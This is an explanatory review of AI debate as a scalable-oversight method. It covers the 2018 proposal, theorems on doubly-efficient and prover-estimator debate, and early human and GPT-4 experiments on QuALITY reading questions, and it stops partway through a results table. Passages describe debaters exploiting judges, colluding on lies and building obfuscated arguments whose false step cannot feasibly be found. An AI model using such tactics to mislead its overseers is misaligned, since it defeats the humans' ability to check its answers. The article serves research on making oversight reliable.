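# Do debate experiments with language models bear out the theory's guarantees of honesty?

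## What is AI debate, and what is it supposed to show about honesty?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give honest answers, including answers that their human supervisors cannot check. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and each system earns a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the best strategy would be to tell the truth. Theorists have since proved versions of this claim under stated assumptions, and other researchers have run debates between people and between language models. Comparing the proofs with the experiments takes care because the experiments often use a slightly different game from the one proposed.

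### Supervising what one cannot check

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more common. This method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters can't do this, training rewards answers for sounding true, whether or not they are. For example, someone who rates a long scientific report without knowing the science can judge little besides the prose.

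Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supplying reliable labels, reward signals or critiques to a model in a way that still works once the model reaches or passes human ability. The overseer must also work with far fewer resources. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

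Irving and colleagues came to debate by asking how much help a supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a model can learn them by imitation. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In still other tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out the flaws, but the person may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the criticism needs to be criticised in turn. In debate, the two systems keep answering each other until the point still in dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post that accompanied the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

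### The game, and a holiday

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Each debater's reward depends on its chance of winning. The game is zero-sum: whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

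The procedure has no answer key. The reward depends entirely on the judge's verdict, so any error the judge makes becomes an error in the training signal. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without having the models argue.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't easily assess that answer alone, since a better place might exist. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of passports and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't stop just because the judge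 feels certain, since in this example that would have ended the debate too early at least once.

The full case for Bali or Alaska is a tree containing every consideration (beaches, February weather, the existence of Hawaii), every reply to each consideration, and every reply to those. No judge could read it all. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and Irving and colleagues argue that this path can represent the whole tree if strong opponents choose it. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so if the passport objection fails, the judge may infer that the unspoken ones would have failed too. For the same reason, a debater may not switch answers halfway. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, because Alice has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

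"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to Go, where a novice cannot assess a professional's opening move but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out. How much the result reveals depends on the players' skill. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won, and the verdict would have reflected that gap in his knowledge.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

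The whole proposal rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a second game, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat that the judge cannot see. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob is claiming that the animal is a dog, so he cannot admit to the eye and calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent another explanation. Each lie commits the liar to further claims about the image, and the opponent needs to find only one that a pixel can disprove. This works only if the revealed pixel is genuine. Irving and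 colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown.

If the claim holds, they hope that a stronger one does too, namely that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the debate game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. They also hope that ordinary training can get near such an equilibrium through self-play, in which a model plays both sides against copies of itself. Self-play had already produced very strong Go programs. It also keeps the two sides matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. But OpenAI conceded in 2018 that no theory guaranteed that self-play would reach optimal play in debate.

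Debaters are rewarded for winning, whether or not what they say is true, so they may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is called judge exploitation. Irving and colleagues admit that training for persuasiveness sounds a lot like training for deception, but argue that the opponent has an incentive to expose every trick. They considered rewarding both debaters for seeming honest instead, but thought this would be worse because nobody can define honesty for this purpose in advance, and the debaters could collude on a consistent set of lies.

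### A way to train, or a way to judge

Debate, as proposed in 2018, is a training procedure. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting a model to argue with itself can approximate debate, but that the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. Neither was practical in 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate. GPT-2 did not yet exist, and Quanta Magazine reports that language models were too weak for an empirical trial.

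When better models became available, many researchers began with experiments that involve no training. They prompt an existing model to argue each side, show a judge the transcript, and record whether the judge picks the right answer. They don't train any model on the verdict. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large study of this "inference-only" kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They treated their tests as a proxy, because the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's signal. Other experimenters add best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of an argument and a second model keeps the one most likely to persuade. Like training, this favors arguments that win, but it can only select from arguments the model was already likely to write.

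Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both roles in debates on mathematics problems. It wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes were for "correct", Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards sum to one instead of zero, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. The researchers then used both rewards to update the model that had played Alice and Bob.

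These designs address different questions. In the October talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) observed that experiments so far had made the judge more accurate, whereas the aim was to train models to be more accurate. An accurate judge is a means to that end, but researchers need to measure separately whether a model trained on the judge's verdicts gives true answers.

### Who picks the side

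In the original game, called free-choice debate, each debater chooses which answer to defend. Both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments use assigned-side debate, in which the researcher gives one debater the correct answer to defend and the other a false one. In these experiments, the "honest" debater is the one assigned the correct answer, regardless of which answer the model would give if asked.

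Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides in early experiments. People tend to tell the truth anyway, so an honest outcome between two volunteers who chose their own sides would show little about debate itself. If the honest player can beat *any* liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to optimal play would become honest. But an experiment can test the honest player only against particular liars, and language models may be poor liars. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues caution that their debaters had all undergone RLHF for honesty, among other things, which may have handicapped the dishonest side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to one coherent line, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position.

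When experimenters assign the sides, they also remove the debater's choice of which answer to defend, which is the choice the theory is about. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues partly restored this choice with what they call open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly and its opponent defends the other. But the model gives that answer without considering which one would win the debate, whereas a debater in the 2018 game picks the answer it expects to win with.

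Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy, a condition with no opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with a persuasive model and a rater who has nobody else to consult. The consultant's answer is correct half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, and consultancy is therefore not hard to beat. A harder comparison is the judge answering without help from any model.

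### Hidden text and QuALITY

Debate is meant for AI systems that are more capable than their judges, but hardly any such systems existed when these experiments began. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that an advantage in knowledge stands in for an advantage in reasoning. In the hidden-text setting, the debaters can read a text, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

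Most of the early studies took their texts from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Twenty-two hired writers read the texts and wrote the questions. Annotators with unlimited time then checked that each question had one clear answer. Another five annotators had 40 seconds to skim the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. The questions that most of these hurried readers missed form the HARD subset, about half the total. In a sample of all questions, the majority vote of readers without a time limit was correct on 93.5% overall and 89.1% of the hard ones.

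Debate researchers keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used only science-fiction stories, since a judge cannot know the plot of an obscure story beforehand. Their debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, so a quotation plays the same role as the pixel in the cat game. Experiments that share this dataset still differ in other details. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a version in which the debaters could quote as much as they liked but never saw each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them.

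This setting is limited because the judge may differ from the debaters only in not having read the story. A judge who read it could answer without any debate, but a person facing mathematics beyond their understanding could not answer just by reading the problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, science and logic where everyone sees the same material and the judge is a weaker model. Whether results carry over between gaps in information and gaps in ability is also an empirical question.

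### Two measurements

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge's verdict matches the known correct answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, which keeps the sides equal in skill. When one copy is assigned the correct answer and the other a wrong one, judge accuracy is also the rate at which the honest copy wins.

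Debater strength is how often a model beats *other* debaters. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair swap sides and average the two results. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, use the win rate against versions of the model saved at other points in training. Many studies convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings counts:

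chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a debater's rating rises just as much when it wins by fooling the judge as when it wins with sound arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore also give each model two separate ratings, one for debates in which it argues for the correct answer and one for debates in which it argues for the false one. The difference between the two ratings measures how much arguing for the correct answer helps the model with that judge.

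## What do the theorems prove, and what do they assume?

Theorists study debate by replacing the human judge with a computer program that can run only for a limited time. They then ask which questions this program can answer correctly when two much more powerful programs argue in front of it. This problem belongs to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The 2018 paper contains a strong result of this kind, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Later theorists dropped that assumption but had to accept other conditions.

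### From checking an answer to judging an argument

A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve without help. The class NP consists of those where such a program can confirm a "yes" once someone supplies the right evidence. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, even though a large one may be hard to fill in.

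Irving and colleagues treat these classes as kinds of supervision. Let H be the judge, a polynomial-time program that reads a question q and anything the debaters have said, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". A judge who works alone can settle the problems in P. If Alice may show the judge one argument x, the judge can also settle questions where the answer is "yes" exactly when

there exists an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

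Every problem in NP has this form. Irving and colleagues compare it to tasks like the robot's backflip, which a person can judge but not perform. Now suppose that Bob may reply with y. Alice needs an argument that survives every possible reply:

there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

The "for all" represents a perfect opponent. If even one reply would sink Alice's argument, Bob will find it. A longer debate adds more of these alternations:

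there exists an x₁ such that, for all y₁, there exists an x₂ such that, for all y₂, … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

Each extra move gives a class at least as large as the one before, and complexity theorists call this series the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains very hard problems, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

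The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines, because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as the alternating formula.

For each problem, the theorist chooses a judge program that suits it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a judge who is fixed in advance, such as a particular person with particular biases. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

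### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate such a debate with the question of how many prime numbers there are below some large number. A judge can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but cannot test them all. So Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

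Suppose the question is how many primes lie between 0 and 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts adds up, and then that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she would still have ended up defending a false claim about a single number. If she had said six at the start, no half would have been wrong and Bob would have had no winning reply, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

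The method scales very well for the judge, because the debate needs only 100 halvings to narrow the roughly 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits down to one. It scales much less well for Bob, who has to know at each step which half's count is wrong, and therefore how many primes each half contains. For numbers of this size, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion, and that number roughly doubles with every two binary digits added. The theorem assumes that both debaters have the computing power they need.

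In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) still assume all-powerful debaters and ask how much of the debate the judge must read. They prove that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out an entire computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and three more to check it. Limits on the debaters' time are therefore a harder problem for this theory than limits on the judge's time.

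### Obfuscated arguments

A debater with limited computing power may know that an opponent is lying but be unable to show where the lie is. This can happen with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into steps so that both debaters know it has a flaw but neither can feasibly find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to find out quickly that x is not prime. But there is no publicly known fast way to factor x on an ordinary computer, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

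Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x, where the smaller factor must lie, into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked the right range every time is one in a million.

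Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and doesn't need to. She has turned a question that Bob can answer easily into subquestions that he can't answer. Nearly every step of her argument is true, so a judge who checked a few steps couldn't tell it from a sound argument. Obfuscated arguments also came up in early debates between people, so the problem isn't limited to cryptography.

The example is consistent with the 2018 theorem, because Bob could factor x under the theorem's assumptions. But it undermines the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since here a lie that takes little computation to tell is infeasible to refute.

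### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her full argument in steps that a person could check. It models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. The debaters have to predict the oracle's answers using what they learned in training, and only the judge's queries take up human time. The simplest version of the protocol has three steps.

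1. Alice writes out every step of the reasoning that leads to her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one human judgement. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

An honest Bob carries out the same reasoning himself, compares it with Alice's, and names the first place where they differ. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest side's work grows only in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. "Doubly" in the name means that both the honest debater and the judge are efficient.

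People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

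This version also requires that small shifts in the raters' probabilities not cause a large shift in the final conclusion. A number K measures how large that shift can be, and the amount of human judgement grows with K². The honest side wins with a probability of at least 60%, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise that probability. The result describes how the number of judgements grows, and even a constant number can be large. With the constants printed in the protocol, settling a single disputed step would take millions of ratings even when K is 1.

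A more basic limitation is that someone has to write down the whole argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanatory post about this work, argues that writing everything down may be impractical. A language model may reach its answer through shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of text, and an argument in steps that a person could judge might be as long as that text.

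The obvious remedy, recursion, would allow obfuscated arguments again. Alice would write the short version, and the debaters would expand only the steps that Bob disputes. But the short version can include steps that neither debater can evaluate, and Alice can hide one false step among them.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and gives Bob an easier job. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published it in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

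1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
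4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the claim in dispute.
6. The last claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict is compared with Bob's probability.

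In the earlier example of the hard-to-factor number, Bob says the probability that x is prime is zero. Alice makes her ten claims, and Bob replies that exactly one is false but he has no idea which. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his earlier answer. Alice picks a range and divides it by ten. Bob now gives each of the smaller claims a 99% chance, which is consistent with 90% for the whole range. After six divisions he is at 99.9999%, and a person checks the tiny range that is left. The person will almost certainly find no factor there, so Alice can gain a millionth of a point by saying that Bob's figure was too low. If the factor is there, she loses almost a whole point. On average she gains nothing, because she knows no better than Bob where the factor is.

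### Stable arguments

Bob can misuse the same reply against an honest prover. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which have to hold. Bob can say that exactly one step is false but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. His probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has very little to gain by challenging any of them.

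Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose random errors, in any pattern, are introduced into the true answers to the subclaims, so that each answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each subclaim creates only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

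Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose that 400 of 600 studies are positive. For the claim to be false, at least 100 of the positive studies must be wrong. Choosing those 100 at random from the 400 keeps each positive study's chance of being wrong as low as possible, at one quarter. The claim is then certain to fail, and since 1 = 4 × ¼, the argument is stable with ρ = 4. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make its conclusion fail every time.

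This requirement rules out many correct arguments, including long mathematical proofs in which every line is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They also argue that the requirement is reasonable where human judgement is fuzzy, since people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact details of many imprecise parts. Still, the prover may know only unstable arguments for some questions that both debaters can answer, and the protocol rejects those arguments even when they are correct.

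### What the prover-estimator theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate recurses, and let R = 1/ρ^(d+1) be the size of the opening reward.

Completeness guarantees that an honest prover can earn at least R on average, however powerful the estimator is, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An estimator that starts with a false probability must eventually either contradict it or disagree with the human verdict. Because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, the prover's gain at that point exceeds its earlier losses.

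Soundness is the guarantee against dishonest provers. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) × R + η,

where η is an error that one can make as small as one likes by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can thus expect about 80% of what an honest prover earns. This half doesn't require stability. If the arguments are unstable, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit on average.

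The two halves together give a result about equilibrium. The relevant kind is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) then chooses the best response. With the prover as leader, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium. The 5 comes from adding up small losses:

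- An honest prover earns at least R − 2εR, where the 2εR allows for rare questions on which the prover lacks an answer or a stable argument.
- If a prover is wrong on a share γ of questions, the estimator can limit it to (1 − γ)R + εR.
- Each player may fall short of its best play by up to εR, which adds another 2εR.

A prover with γ of 5ε or more would do better by switching to honesty, so it can't be at equilibrium. If ε is 1%, a prover at equilibrium is right more than 95% of the time.

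The standard for "approximate" is strict. With ρ = 4, five rounds of recursion and ε = 1%, R is 1/4,096, and each player must come within about 2.4 millionths of a point of its best result, in a game where the final round alone can be worth a whole point. The conditions on the arguments are just as strict, since each may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion when q is ten.

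The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no usable way to find one. It builds the estimator step by step with a standard optimisation method. Every step needs the true answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say are available only with exponential computing power. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the prover can still do well by lying on a few of them.

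The 2025 preprint of this work had an error in its main theorem, so the guarantee had no valid proof until the July 2026 revision. The preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The revision uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, as in the definition above. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the revision's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

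*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that the division is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random with suitable weights. In the drug example, if most studies are negative, Alice must be wrong about at least a quarter of the 400 she calls positive, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. Over d rounds the chance is at least one in ρ^d, and with enough repetitions Bob is almost certain to catch her.

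This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better. To handle less stable arguments, theorists will have to assume something about how people judge.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

All of these guarantees assume a reliable judge. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a program chosen to fit the problem. In the later theorems, the oracle's answers define what is true. None of the proofs covers a judge with systematic errors that a debater could learn to exploit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023. Irving and colleagues had suggested that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but they did not know whether people are above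 that threshold.

Even a judge who reasons perfectly can reach the wrong answer if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to a true answer. They analyse a simple game in which each debater reveals one true fact per round, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, either debater can reveal all of them, so the debate is truth-promoting.

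The correct answer may lose if there are more facts than the debaters have time to reveal. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 100 switches are on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and there is time to reveal only 98. The judge's belief stays at 50% whatever the debaters reveal, so a debater who answers "50%" beats one who gives the correct answer, even though neither has lied about any switch.

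### Five predictions

These theorems, along with the hopes that Irving and colleagues stated beside theirs, lead to five predictions that experiments can test.

1. On each question, the honest side is favoured.
2. Debaters who are free to choose defend true answers.
3. Rebuttal helps the judge.
4. Verdicts stay right as both debaters get stronger.
5. Training reaches the honest equilibrium and stays there.

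Each result gives the honest side an advantage under a different assumption. The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, doubly-efficient debate assumes that Alice can write out the full argument, and the protocol of Li and colleagues assumes that the argument is stable. These results apply to each question separately, so a high average is not enough to confirm them. A judge who is right in 80% of debates might be right four times out of five on every question, which would fit the theory. Or the judge might be right every time on most questions and wrong every time on the rest, where the liar would be favoured.

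If the true answer wins, a debater who wants to win will choose it. The 1 − 5ε result shows this directly for the prover, but only at an equilibrium. Testing it requires free-choice debates, in which debaters choose which answer to defend.

The case for rebuttal comes from comparing complexity classes. A judge who hears one argument and no reply can settle only questions in NP. Adding a reply lets the same kind of judge settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. This is a gain if the levels differ, as complexity theorists generally believe. The theory therefore predicts that rebuttal helps only when the judge can't verify a one-sided case alone, which rules out questions like the completed sudoku.

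The 2018 theorem proves that the verdict is right when both debaters are perfect. A steady rise in judge accuracy as debaters get stronger would be compatible with this, but no theorem implies it. In the prime-counting debate with 100 halvings, one wrong choice by Bob is enough for Alice's lie to go uncaught. If he makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, he catches the lie in about 3 debates out of 100,000. At 99% he catches it in 37% of debates, and at 99.9% in 90%. Accuracy could therefore stay very low through a long period of improvement and then rise sharply. It could also fall for a while, for instance if debaters learn to construct obfuscated arguments before they learn to answer them.

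The prediction about training is that self-play will find the honest equilibrium and that training will then remain stable. Neither part follows from the theorems above. Irving and colleagues described how stability might fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest and, no longer encountering lies, forget how to expose them. One debater could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues were also unsure how debaters would behave near an equilibrium, and real training can at best get near one. For prover-estimator debate, ordinary self-play may not be the right procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response.

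Some recent theory about learning in debate gives reasons for caution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which play, averaged over time, converges to an equilibrium. But that work assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct and that the debaters can use a powerful optimisation routine. Lechner and colleagues instead study debaters who have to learn, one verdict at a time, what convinces the judge.

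In one of their examples, a question has two possible answers, and the proposer can open with either of two arguments. The first argument leads to the correct verdict whatever the opponent says, while the second lets the opponent determine the verdict. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, which has a probability of one in four, and the opponent happens to concede. The proposer wins, so it has no incentive to change, and it gives the wrong answer forever without trying the honest strategy that would also win.

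The opponent's seemingly foolish behaviour is optimal under the usual objective of minimising worst-case losses, because in the worst case the opponent loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues fix this example by counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. They then give another example in which opposed debaters with this better objective are still wrong half the time in the worst case, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

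Lechner and colleagues also let the judge err. In ordinary online learning, the learner normally sees the correct label after each guess, and if a few labels are wrong, its error rate settles near the rate of wrong labels. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts. They construct problems where the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even if the debaters cooperate. Even when the judge rarely errs, the trained debaters can therefore give wrong answers much more often than the judge errs.

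## Do judges do better when people or prompted models debate?

Experiments with hired debaters or prompted models can show whether hearing both sides helps a judge, though not how models would behave after being trained to debate. If hearing both sides doesn't help the judge, a debater has little reason to prefer the true answer.

### Quotations helped and arguments didn't

The first experiments on QuALITY used human writers and human judges, and the arguments made no clear difference. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a very short form of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for answers the researchers assigned them, using at most 500 characters and one to three supporting quotations. Half of the arguments defended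 a wrong answer. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their side, so they were rewarded for persuading, as an AI debater would be.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to search a story of about 5,000 words. Each worker saw some questions with the story alone, some with the story and both sides' quotations, and some with the written arguments as well. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. In a later survey, workers who said they had read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who had not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

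One possible reason is that each writer had made a case without seeing the other's, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false one. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore had ten writers add counter-arguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right on 74.8% of questions with the story and the quotations, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining if they were less than 75% confident, judges made fewer mistakes, but about as many with the arguments as without them.

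The two-turn study tests prediction 3, that rebuttal helps the judge, and the result goes against it. Bad writing doesn't explain this, since two readers gave a sample of the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10. But the theory predicts that rebuttal helps a judge who can't verify a one-sided case, and these judges could look things up. Five minutes and a set of well-chosen quotations are often enough to verify such a case. The debate was also limited, because the writers of the original arguments couldn't answer the counter-arguments.

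### Skilled people, then GPT-4

Michael and colleagues used the hidden-text setting, so their judges couldn't look anything up. The judges could question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked, but each round slightly lowered the judge's score. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also ran the game with GPT-4 as the debater and humans as judges.

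| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

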